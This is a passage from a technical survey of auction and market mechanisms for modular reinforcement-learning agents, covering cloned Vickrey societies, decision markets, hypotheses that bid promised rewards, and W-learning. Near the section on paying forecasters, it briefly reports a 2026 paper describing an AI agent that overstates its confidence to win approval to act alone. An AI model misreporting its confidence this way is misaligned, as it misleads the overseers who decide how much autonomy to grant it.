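Suppose the right-mover bids 1 at s3 instead of 0.792. It pays no more than before, because it would have won anyway and the winner pays the runner-up's bid. But the left-mover at s4 can now sell s3 for 1, which is worth 0.99 to it after discounting, while the right-mover at s4 values winning at 0.8. So the left-mover wins, and the agent turns back when it is one step from the goal. Any bid at s3 above about 0.81 has the same effect.

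Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Here a specialist can overbid without paying for it, whereas in the Hayek machine's bubble, described earlier, each buyer paid what the seller received, so someone eventually took the loss.

Their remedy is to create at least two specialists with each skill. The designer makes these copies; a sub-agent that could copy itself might use the copies to game an auction. Clones have the same Q-value, so when they bid honestly, the highest and second-highest bids are equal and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. The main theorem is that in this "cloned Vickrey society", bidding Q-values is a Nash equilibrium in which every winner pays what it bid.

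The clones close the gap only if both bid the same amount. If one right-mover bids 1 at s3 and its clone bids 0.792, the winner pays 0.792 and the seller still receives 1. Specialists that are learning also vary their bids at random. If two clones each draw their bids uniformly between 0.7 and 0.9, the higher bid averages 0.833 and the lower 0.767, so the mechanism adds an average of 0.067 to each sale, which is more than the right-mover's true advantage of 0.016 at s4.

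### Three payment rules

Chang and colleagues therefore compared three ways of settling each sale. The table shows the result of each when the two highest bids for a state are 0.8 and 0.3.

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bucket brigade | 0.8 | 0.8 | bidders gain by bidding below their valuation |
| Vickrey | 0.3 | 0.8 | the mechanism creates 0.5 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 0.3 | 0.3 | the seller learns too low a value for the state |

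The theorem uses the Vickrey rule. If clones bid identically, all three rules transfer the same amount, so the choice of rule matters only when bids are noisy or a skill has no clone.

Chang and colleagues built an environment called Duality to show how the credit-conserving rule fails without clones. It has two useful states, s0 and s1, and a trap with endless penalties. Specialist L can move from s1 to s0 for a reward of 0.5, but if it acts at s0 it falls into the trap. Specialist R can move from s0 to s1 for 0.5, or stay at s1 for 0.3. The best policy alternates between the two states and earns 0.5 per step.

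At s0, L bids 0 to avoid the trap. R wins and pays L's bid of 0, so whoever sells s0 receives nothing. Winning at s1 is therefore worth 0.5 to L. R can stay at s1, earn 0.3 and resell s1 for L's bid of 0.5, so winning is worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.795 to R. R wins every time, and the agent earns 0.3 a step forever. This happens even though both specialists bid honestly, because the price of s0 doesn't reflect its value.

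Adding a clone of R makes two buyers compete for s0, which raises its price to its full value. Over an endless run, the Q-values at s1 are 50 for L and 49.8 for R, so L wins and the agent alternates. In the experiment, the society with clones learned a better policy than the one without.

### The experiments

In all the experiments, each bidding policy was a neural network that produced a probability distribution over bids between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues trained the networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The two clones of a skill shared one network but drew their bids separately.

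The simplest test was a single choice among four arms that paid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A random subset of specialists sat out each round, so even the weaker ones sometimes won. The cloned Vickrey society bid closest to the true values and earned the most. Without clones, the second-price bids were more spread out, as expected, because the specialist for the best arm then wins with any bid above 0.6 and has no reason to settle on 0.8. The other two comparisons, a first-price auction and a version with no payments, also had no clones, so this test can't separate the effect of the payment rule from that of cloning.

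Chain does separate them, because Chang and colleagues ran all three payment rules with and without clones, for up to 20 steps per episode:

| Rule | Without clones | With clones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bucket brigade | bids close to 0 | the reward spreads back along the chain |
| Vickrey | bubble: left outbids right | bubble: left outbids right |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | bids close to 0 | the reward spreads back, with bids closer to the Q-values |

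No society without clones found the best policy. Under the two rules that conserve credit, a lone buyer either bid very little or paid very little, so almost none of the reward reached the earlier states. The cloned society with the credit-conserving Vickrey rule learned fastest. The ordinary Vickrey rule still produced a bubble with clones, so the version with the theorem's payment rule failed in practice. Chang and colleagues used the credit-conserving rule in their larger experiments.

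One of these was the two-room world with the red door and the two goals. After the society had learned to reach the green goal, Chang and colleagues moved the reward to the blue one. They compared the society with a single PPO policy that chose among the same three skills. The society learned the first task faster and adapted to the second much faster. Another PPO policy, which had to choose basic movements instead of skills, never learned the first task. During the switch, more of the single policy's weights changed than the society's, and by larger amounts. Chang and colleagues propose that the society adapts faster because its parts can change independently, though they call this evidence suggestive. They averaged the results over only three runs.

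The other larger experiment, Mental Rotation, used images of handwritten digits. Each image had been rotated by 60 degrees in one direction or the other, then shifted up, down, left or right by 29% of its width. The 60,000 digits and eight combinations gave 480,000 possible images. Six skills (two rotations and four shifts), each with a clone, competed to turn the image back into one that a fixed classifier could recognise. The reward was 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, so the mean return of 0.933 (standard deviation 0.014) means the classifier got about 93% of the images right. This shows that an auction can assemble a short computation, but Chang and colleagues report no other method's score on the task.

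### Does cloning remove the bad equilibrium?

Chang and colleagues give a second reason for cloning. They present the two bidders with values of 1 and 2 and bids of 100 and 0 as an example of what can go wrong without enough competition, and argue that clones supply it. But adding clones doesn't remove this equilibrium. Suppose A and B each have a clone:

| Bidder | Value | Bid | Utility | Utility if it outbids A |
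| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 100 | 1 | |
| A's clone | 1 | 0 | 0 | −99 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | −98 |
| B's clone | 2 | 0 | 0 | −98 |

If A bids 100 and the others bid 0, A wins and pays 0. Any other bidder would have to pay 100 to outbid A, so none has a reason to change its bid. The same is true with ten clones or a thousand. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of equilibrium for any number of bidders. Limiting bids to the range 0 to 1 doesn't prevent it. With values of 0.4 and 0.8, the weaker bidder can bid 1 while everyone else bids 0, and a rival could only tie with it and risk paying 1.

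The bidder that clones were supposed to restrain can therefore still win, but clones can make such a set of bids harder to reach or maintain during learning. If A and its clone share a network, they draw their bids from the same distribution. When one bids around 100, so does the other, and the winner pays around 100 for something worth 1. Training then pushes both bids down. Chang and colleagues also tried clones with separate networks and found little difference in overall performance. With separate networks, the downward pressure on A's bid has to come from random variation in its rivals' bids. A loses money whenever a rival happens to bid between 1 and 100, and more rivals make this more likely. None of the experiments started from a lopsided set of bids like this one, so they don't show how reliably learners would escape it.

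The uniqueness result for tasks with a fixed last step excludes this equilibrium, because bidding 1 weakly dominates bidding 100. But trial and error doesn't necessarily eliminate weakly dominated bids.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that bidders never risk a loss by overbidding. *Liquid Price of Anarchy* (2015) describes this assumption as standard and points out that equilibria in a second-price auction for one item can otherwise be arbitrarily bad. Under the assumption, A would bid at most 1, and B could win by bidding slightly more and gain about 1, so the bad equilibrium would disappear. Enforcing such a limit inside a machine would require knowing what winning is worth to each specialist, which the auction was meant to reveal.

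### What later work scaled up

In a follow-up, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied tasks with only two or three decisions. In one, the agent learned to take actions A, B and C in order, and then had to replace C with D. The cloned Vickrey society adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, although the two had learned the original task about equally fast. In PPO, the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so changing one affects the others. An error at the last step can therefore disturb correct choices made earlier. The society changed the bids for C and D with less effect on the rest.

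PPO adapted faster when each action had its own network, but still more slowly than the society. In another test, the agent learned a second task and then returned to the first. PPO with separate networks recovered as quickly as the society, while ordinary PPO took more than ten times as long.

These results are stronger evidence for modular learning than for auctions. The 2021 paper shows that tabular Q-learning has the same kind of independence if the sequence of decisions contains no cycles. It also says that other methods that learn values one step at a time could get it by using a separate network for each action. The experiments compared the society only with versions of PPO, so they don't show whether the market adds anything to such a method. The same doubt applies to the faster switch in the two-room world.

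Gemp and colleagues applied the chain of auctions to language models in 2026 but dropped the clones. With exact clones, the winner pays its valuation and makes no profit, so a company that supplies an agent has no reason to take part, let alone copy its product. This objection matters less when one designer owns all the specialists, because the designer can make them bid.

They first tested the payment rules on a simulated network of translators, each with its own costs, where a finished task earned $1. With one translator for each pair of languages, many states had only one serious buyer:

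- Under the Vickrey rule, the buyer paid nothing, and the platform had to pay the seller itself, $0.88 in one case.
- Under the credit-conserving rule, the seller received nothing.
- In a first-price auction, the buyer learned to bid almost nothing.

Under the last two rules, the earlier translators couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt. This left other states with only one buyer, and the failure spread back through the whole network. Duality was built to show the same weakness, but with costs added, that weakness destroys the market.

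Competitors with somewhat different costs were enough to restore the market without exact clones. With two competitors per language pair, two of the four bidding algorithms worked reliably in first-price auctions, and with four per pair, all of them did. Gemp and colleagues then chose first-price auctions for their language-model experiments, so they scaled up the market without the truthful payments in the 2020 theorem.

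The learning method, PPO, didn't carry over reliably either. In a research task that required gathering facts from several publishers, a market trained with PPO succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 73.4% for one using a simpler rule that lowers a bidder's bids after a win and raises them after a loss. PPO compares each profit with the bidder's past average. As competition increases and profits shrink, even a winning bid earns less than that average, so PPO lowers bids when it should raise them. PPO did work on a set of hard mathematics problems, where the auction reached 74.83% accuracy, compared with 72.59% for a language model prompted to decide when to continue.

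In the research task, the bidding policies also relied on a separate language model, which rated from 0 to 10 how useful each agent would be at every step. The 2020 specialists had to judge the state for themselves, though in much simpler worlds. *Economy of Minds* also applies internal auctions to language models, but with frozen bids and bucket-brigade payments, so it doesn't test whether specialists can learn to bid honestly.

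All these systems sell the entire state to one sub-agent at a time, so sub-agents can't work in parallel. In 2025, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proposed a "wide market", where sub-agents own separate parts of the state and none has to value the whole, but they left open how to express standard reinforcement-learning tasks in this form. The market also needs prices that balance supply and demand for many goods at once, which are often intractable to compute.

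## Choosing by predicted reward: decision markets and hypotheses that bid promises

In a bid for control, a sub-agent states how much winning is worth to it. It could instead forecast the reward an action will bring, and the machine could compare that forecast with the actual reward. But the machine gets a result only for the action it takes, so it can't check forecasts about the other actions.

### How to profit from a bad decision

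The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Each action has its own market, in which traders forecast how likely the action is to succeed. The decision maker takes the action with the best final forecast. Bets on that action pay out according to the result, and the decision maker cancels all other bets.

The payments follow a scoring rule, a formula that compares a forecast with what happened. Under a quadratic rule, a trader that moves a forecast from p to p′ receives

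(p − x)² − (p′ − x)²

where x is 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability of success is q, the payment averages (p − q)² − (p′ − q)², which is highest when p′ = q. A trader that thinks only about the current trade therefore does best by being honest, as long as its forecast can't affect which bets count.

In a decision market, a trader can profit from a false forecast. Suppose the current forecasts of success are 0.3 for action A and 0.6 for action B, and the last trader knows that the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7. If it corrects both forecasts, the machine takes B and pays the trader an average of 0.01 for improving B's forecast. If it corrects A but lowers B to 0.4, the machine takes A and pays an average of 0.04, but the chance of success drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The trader loses nothing on the false forecast because the market for B is void when the machine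 takes A, and, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out, trades in a void market have no financial effect on the trader.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm drew attention to this problem in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company chooses between solar and wind energy. The market is right about wind and too optimistic about solar. If an expert honestly corrects the solar prediction, the company invests in wind and cancels the solar market, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar and the expert collects a reward for the correction.

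The trick depends on trading last, but every market has a last trader. If someone traded after the manipulator in the example with A and B, they could earn 0.09 by moving B from 0.4 back up to 0.7, and the manipulator would then lose 0.08.

A single forecaster has a different incentive to lie, because predictable outcomes earn higher scores. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. An honest forecast scores −0.69 on average for the first action and −0.56 for the second, whose outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster therefore claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, so the decision maker takes the second.

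### Sometimes taking the worse action

Chen and colleagues restore the incentive to forecast honestly by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing each payment by that chance. Suppose the machine takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Before the division, correcting A's forecast is still worth 0.04 on average when the bet on A counts. If the machine takes A only 10% of the time, it pays ten times as much when it does, so the trader still expects 0.04.

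| The trader's forecasts | Gain on A | Gain on B | Average payment in Hanson's market | Average payment with random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 0.5, B 0.7 (honest) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| A 0.5, B 0.4 (manipulative) | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

Every forecast now counts in full in expectation, whichever action looks best. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions that are less likely to be marked unless the assistant gives those questions correspondingly more weight.

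They also prove that the decision maker must choose with some randomness to give traders a strict incentive to be honest about every action. If an action is never taken, a trader's forecast for it has no effect on what the trader earns. However, each action needs only a tiny chance of being taken, and the decision maker can set the exact probabilities after seeing the final forecasts.

Payments are divided by the probability of taking the action, so they become very large when that probability is tiny. Before the division, correcting A's forecast pays 0.24 if A succeeds and −0.16 if it fails. If the machine takes A one time in a thousand, those figures become 240 and −160. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns of large worst-case losses for the decision maker, and *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*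 (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party. Inside a machine, the traders are at risk too, since a sub-agent with a wealth of 10 can't pay 160.

The other drawback is that the machine sometimes has to take an action with a lower predicted reward. A 10% chance of taking A does little harm if B is only slightly better, but nobody would want a robot to drive off a ledge one time in ten to check a forecast. Hudson doubts that people could commit to such a rule, and says a machine-learning system would need vast amounts of training data to learn from events that almost never happen.

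### Paying forecasters in shares

The decision maker could ask an expert to recommend an action, rather than asking about every action, and pay the expert a share of the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, identify every payment rule of this kind that gives the expert no reason to mislead. Each amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project.

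Suppose one share pays 1 if the action succeeds, and the price of the next small fraction of a share, per whole share, equals the number of shares the expert already holds. An expert that recommends B expects each share to return 0.7, so it buys until the price reaches 0.7. Its 0.7 shares cost 0.245 in total and return 0.49 on average, for a profit of 0.245. If it recommended A, it would stop at 0.5 shares and make only 0.125. It therefore recommends the better action, and the number of shares it buys shows how likely it thinks that action is to succeed. The decision maker can then always follow the recommendation instead of randomising.

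Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward the expert for predicting only the expected value of the recommended action, and nothing else about its outcome. If the payment also depended on predicting how variable the results will be, for example, the expert would prefer actions that are easy to predict. With several experts, the rule also has to forbid betting against the project, since an expert that profits from failure has a reason to recommend actions likely to fail.

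Sharing the proceeds this way also makes it hard to pay experts according to their contribution. A prediction market pays traders for moving the price towards the truth. But under the share rules, an expert whose information changes the decision may earn no more than one whose information changes nothing, if both expect the project to do equally well. Oesterheld and Conitzer's only suggestion is to vary the number of shares according to how useful each expert's information is expected to be.

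The share rules require a numerical measure of success, which Hudson considers hard to specify in general. This objection is weaker for an agent that already learns from a numerical reward. A specialist that draws on that reward effectively owns shares already.

Hudson's own solution keeps the forecasts but uses two or more forecasters, and gives each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the machine towards a predictable action, because that raises everyone's score equally. The machine takes the action that receives the highest forecast from any forecaster. Suppose one forecaster understates B at 0.4 and the other honestly says 0.7. The machine takes B, and under a quadratic score the first forecaster scores 0.09 less than the second. The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a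 small simulation, training on this kind of score also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

None of these payments is enough to ensure honest forecasts if a forecaster has a stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't care which action the decision maker takes, but an advocate does. If A is worth 1 to an advocate and B is worth nothing, the manipulation in the table reduces its expected payment by 0.09 even with random choice, but raises A's chance of being chosen from 10% to 90%, which is worth 0.8. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a similar conflict in an AI agent that needs approval to act alone and gets it by reporting high confidence. Scoring the agent's accuracy on every task doesn't remove its incentive to overstate its confidence.

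### Hypotheses that promise a reward

The approaches so far try to give forecasters a reason to be honest. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an auction that works without one. They wanted a theory of rational choice for agents that can't work out every consequence of what they know, and they give two examples of why the standard theory fails such agents.

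In one example, an agent chooses between a certain 0.6 and the value, 0 or 1, of an extremely remote binary digit of π. Under the standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit and then choose, which doesn't help if the calculation would take too long. In the other example, the "simplified adversarial offer", one option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the 0.5 option in this situation, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew what both options would pay would also know its own choice, and would then prefer the option it doesn't choose, which is a contradiction.

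Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions, each followed by a reward between 0 and 1. The agent has a list of hypotheses, which could be all the computer programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent chooses an option too, and estimates the reward it will get. Their criterion uses four terms:

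- The agent does not overestimate if, in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- A test set for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended.
- The record of a hypothesis is the total reward in its test set minus the total it promised in those rounds.
- The agent covers a hypothesis if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate only finitely often, or if its record falls without limit over the rounds in which it does so.

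A boundedly rational inductive agent does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis on its list. It can keep rejecting a hypothesis's higher promises only if it has tested that hypothesis and the rewards have kept falling short. Both conditions are necessary. An agent that always estimated 1 would cover every hypothesis, because none could promise more, but it could still make arbitrarily bad choices. So could an agent that never overestimated because it always estimated 0.

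### The auction in five steps

To show that such agents can exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one from an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a wealth, which starts at zero. Every round goes as follows:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The highest bidder wins.
3. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
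4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
5. Every hypothesis, including the losers, receives a small allowance.

In the adversarial offer, suppose hypothesis 1 always recommends the risky option and promises a reward of 1, while a safe hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 0.5. If hypothesis 1 has a wealth of 0.8, it bids 0.8 and wins. The agent takes the risky option, which pays 0 because the agent took it, and hypothesis 1 loses all its wealth. The safe hypothesis wins the following rounds, paying 0.5 and receiving 0.5 each time.

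Hypothesis 1 can win again once its allowance has built up to more than 0.5. In a Hayek machine a bankrupt sub-agent disappears, but here every hypothesis gets endless further chances, because the agent can't be sure that a hypothesis that failed in the past will always fail. The chances become rarer over time. One suitable allowance for hypothesis number i in round n is

1 / (n · i²)

If hypothesis 1 runs out of money in round 100, it will have enough for its next test in about round 165, and for the two after that in about rounds 272 and 448. The tests never stop, but they take up a shrinking share of the rounds.

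Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to an unlimited amount over time, and the average amount the machine hands out per round must shrink to zero. The proof that the auction works relies on these two conditions.

No hypothesis can go into debt, so the winners' total losses can't exceed the total allowance. These losses equal the amount by which the agent has overestimated its rewards. Since the average allowance per round shrinks to zero, so does the average overestimate, unless it is already negative.

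The proof of coverage uses the fact that a hypothesis never pays more than it promised when it wins, so its wealth is always at least its total allowance plus its record. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid and still loses, its wealth must be less than its promise, and so less than 1. Its total allowance grows without limit, so if it keeps losing this way, its record must fall without limit.

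### What the agent is sure to earn

Suppose that in every round some option pays at least a known amount, and that a program on the list can find this option and compute the amount. The agent will then earn at least that much on average in the long run. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly the guaranteed amount. Its record can't fall below zero because it never breaks a promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimates are at least as high as the guaranteed amount, and since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least that high too. In the adversarial offer, the agent must therefore average at least 0.5 per round, which it can only do by choosing the safe option almost all the time.

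A similar guarantee holds for options with random payoffs. If a program on the list can compute an option's average payoff, the agent does at least as well as that average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same for payoff sequences that are not random but that no program within the time limit can tell apart from random ones.

Binary digits of π are thought to be such a sequence. Suppose that in each round the agent can either bet on the next in a series of remote digits, earning the digit's value, or take a sure amount that alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. Always betting and always taking the sure amount each earn 0.5 on average. The agent does best by betting when the sure amount is 0.3 and taking the sure amount when it is 0.7, which earns 0.6 on average.

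One hypothesis pushing the agent towards this policy always promises the sure amount. Others recommend choosing the digit and promise slightly less than 0.5, such as 0.49. Following them earns more on average than they promise, so their records rise and the agent can't keep rejecting them. Its estimate must therefore approach 0.5 or the sure amount, whichever is higher. Its rewards can match such estimates only if it chooses well, which it can do without calculating any digit in advance.

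A more common way to judge a learning agent is by its regret, which is how much more it could have earned from other options. In the adversarial offer, an agent that sensibly takes 0.5 every time also has a regret of 0.5 every time, because the option it turns down would have paid 1. Oesterheld and colleagues count only the rewards that the agent gets. They give another example in which the payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent chooses its first option:

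| Choice | First option pays | Second option pays | Agent earns | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the first (p = 1) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always the second (p = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that minimises regret here earns a third as much. The example is a version of Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists have long disagreed about that problem, and some would defend the second option, but a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first.

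### Two such agents in a game

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two of these agents playing a game against each other repeatedly. The agents can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice, whatever the other did.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each agent gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent can guarantee itself at least 0.2 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each agent more than this, so two agents can converge to it or come arbitrarily close, even though each considers only the current round's reward.

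In the proof, the agents cooperate in most rounds. In a few rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than its estimate, and the other picks the action that is worst for the testing agent. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 0.9 then yields only 0.2, so its record worsens and the agent is allowed to ignore it. Defecting in the cooperative rounds would have earned 1, but the criterion doesn't require the agent to test hypotheses in representative rounds.

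The theorem proves that some pairs of agents that meet the criterion cooperate, and it constructs those pairs by coordinating their tests. In the auction, a hypothesis is tested when it has enough wealth to win, so the theorem doesn't show that two auction-based agents would end up cooperating. The theorem also allows patterns that are barely better than constant mutual defection.

### Why the bidders need not be honest

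The proof for the auction doesn't depend on why a hypothesis makes its promises, so hypotheses can be mistaken, random or written to mislead. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.2 loses 0.7 each time it wins with a full bid, and it can continue only until its wealth runs out.

A hypothesis that promises too little makes a profit whenever it wins, as in any first-price auction. This does little harm here because the list of hypotheses is broad. If one program promises 0.3 for an option that pays 0.5, another program on the list recommends the same option and promises 0.5. Once this rival has enough wealth, it outbids the first. Oesterheld and colleagues say that they chose a first-price auction mainly for simplicity and that a second-price or even a third-price auction would do just as well.

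A hypothesis can still build up wealth by promising less reward than it delivers, then spend that wealth on bad recommendations. If it has earned 45, it can promise a reward of 0.9 in each of 50 rounds and deliver nothing. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the average over all rounds, and the agent earned more than it estimated while the hypothesis was saving up.

The promises are essential. Without them, the agent could compare the average reward each hypothesis had earned, but those averages depend on when each hypothesis was tried. Suppose the agent can see what each option pays. One hypothesis always picks the best option, and another picks the worst option that pays more than 0.5. If the agent tries the first when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.4 and the second earns 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. With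 promises, the first would have promised 0.9 in the second round and won the auction. Trying hypotheses at random would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues prefer not to make rationality depend on a source of randomness.

Their work builds partly on logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh summarise it, the method assigns a probability to a mathematical statement using prices in a market that roughly pays off when someone proves the statement.

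### How long is the long run?

The guarantees describe what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity. How soon a good hypothesis can make itself heard depends on the allowance. A more generous allowance helps, but it also pays for more bad tests, as a comparison of two schedules that both meet the conditions shows:

| Allowance for hypothesis i in round n | Rounds until hypothesis 10 has received 0.5 | Limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds |
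| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / (n · i²) | about 3 × 10²¹ | 0.012 |
| 1 / (√n · i²) | about 660 | 0.10 |

Even with the second schedule, hypothesis 1,000 would need more than 60 billion rounds to receive 0.5. It could get there sooner by winning some rounds with small bids, but the theory doesn't guarantee that such rounds will occur. A list of all short programs has far more than 1,000 entries, so a practical version would have to start with a short list of good candidates. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their theory can help build better real systems.

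The agent also has to do more computing than any of its hypotheses. It can be proved that no agent can cover every program that runs within a certain time limit and stay within that limit itself. If an agent could, one of those programs could compute the agent's next action, recommend a different one and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never test this program, even though the program would keep promising more than the agent's estimate. In the auction, the extra computing can grow as slowly as the designer likes.

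Testing hypotheses endlessly is reasonable only if the agent can survive the tests. If a hypothesis keeps recommending driving off a ledge and promising a reward of 1, the agent will eventually follow the recommendation. The theory sets the lowest possible reward at 0 and assumes that another decision always follows.

A promise covers only the current round's reward. In Chang and colleagues' two-room world, a hypothesis that recommends opening the red door can't keep a promise of more than 0, because the reward comes only later, so it loses money every time it promises more. The general market of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh combines wealth-limited bids and allowances for newcomers with bucket-brigade payments, which would give the door-opener an income. But the proofs of Oesterheld and colleagues don't directly apply to this market, because whether a sub-agent keeps its promise depends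 on what the next buyer is willing to pay.

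## One policy for each objective, bidding for control, 1995 to 2026

The hypotheses of Oesterheld and colleagues propose different ways to earn the same reward, whereas each advocate has its own reward. If one advocate is rewarded for finding food and another for avoiding predators, both can forecast their own rewards perfectly and still propose opposite moves. Checking their forecasts against results can't show which of them should be in control, so the bids have to reflect how much control matters to each.

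### Bidding the loss from being overruled

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed that an advocate should bid what it loses when the robot doesn't obey it. Each advocate learns Q-values from its own rewards. In every state s, it proposes the action a with its highest Q-value and bids a number W(s), and the robot carries out the proposal with the highest bid. The advocates that lost then update their bids:

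W(s) ← (1 − α) · W(s) + α · [ Q(s, a) − ( r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ) ]

Q(s, a) is what the advocate expected to get if the robot obeyed it. The inner bracket is what it got instead, which is its reward r under the winner's action plus the discounted value of its best action b in the next state s′. The learning rate α is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so W is the average of the losses so far.

The winner doesn't update its bid. If it did, the bid would sink towards zero, because the winner has no loss while the robot takes its preferred action. A rival would then overtake it, and control would keep changing hands. With the winner's bid frozen, a rival can take the lead only after a loss larger than that bid. There are at most n² such losses among n advocates, so the lead eventually stops changing. Humphrys calls this a sketch of a proof, because the bids are averages of noisy samples and can be temporarily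 wrong.

The final winner can depend on which sub-agent leads first. In one of his examples, A loses 3 when B is in control, B loses 9 when C is in control, and there are no other losses. If B leads first, A's bid rises to 3, and A takes control and keeps it. If C leads first, B's bid rises to 9 and B takes control, after which A's bid of 3 is too low to displace B. A is the best choice, since no sub-agent loses anything when A is in control, but the method selects A only from some starting points.

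Humphrys tested the method on a simulated robot that carried food to a nest on a 10 × 10 grid while a predator wandered. The robot had one advocate each for food, the nest and predators, and a genetic algorithm chose the sizes of their rewards. He scored the robot with five formulas that weighted food and safety differently, and wrote four programs by hand for comparison. The evolved robots beat the best handwritten program on four of the five formulas. Under the formula that gave food the most weight, the robot brought home 3.65 pieces of food and met the predator 0.41 times per run, against 3.52 and 0.49 for the best handwritten program. The food and nest advocates needed tables for 20 and 9 situations, whereas a single learner that took both sets of inputs would have needed 180.

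Advocates don't pay for control in W-learning. The update rule fixes the bid, so an advocate can't exaggerate unless someone changes its rewards. But the rule can underestimate an advocate's loss, because the term max Q(s′, b) is accurate only if the robot obeys the advocate from the next step on. Suppose an advocate's target is worth 10 and is two steps away, with γ = 0.9, so the advocate expects 9. If a rival moves the robot one step further away, the advocate still expects 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so it bids the difference of 1.71. If the rival then stays in control for good, the real loss is 9.

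### Adding up the values instead

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a central arbitrator that adds up the advocates' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. This method can find a compromise that an auction for control misses, as in the earlier example with three advocates.

They found that the result depends on how the advocates learn. With Q-learning, each advocate updates its value for an action towards

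r + γ · max Q(s′, b)

as in W-learning, and the whole agent ends up with a worse policy than it could have. With Sarsa, another standard learning rule, the update is towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the arbitrator actually takes next. If every advocate learns this way, the whole agent reaches the best policy for the sum of their rewards.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly the first rule can fail. Suppose a robot can wait or go to one of two goals, each worth 10 to a different advocate, and the task ends when it reaches either. With γ = 0.9, advocates that expect to be in charge from the next step on report these values:

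| Action | First advocate | Second advocate | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Go to the first goal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to the second goal | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The robot waits, and since nothing has changed, it waits forever. Each advocate values waiting as if its own preferred action will come next, although that can be true for only one of them. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because waiting has the strictly highest sum. Under Sarsa, an advocate learns the value of waiting from the action the arbitrator actually takes next. If the arbitrator would go to the first goal next, waiting is worth 9 to the first advocate and 0 to the second. That total is less than the sum for going now, so the robot goes.

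The robot can get stuck even without the option of waiting. Laroche and colleagues describe a character in a maze with three fruits in different directions, where each step towards one fruit moves it away from the other two. If the discount factor γ is above 0.5, the character walks into the wall forever. A low γ prevents this, but it also makes distant rewards almost worthless.

An auction for control doesn't get stuck in the two-goal example, because neither advocate proposes waiting. It can still waste time by sending the robot back and forth between the goals as the bids change.

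Laroche and colleagues point out that the Sarsa result doesn't cover advocates that see only part of the state, even though smaller inputs are one reason to split an agent up. Adding up values also rewards an advocate for inflating them, as does any scheme without payments.

### Bidding from a budget

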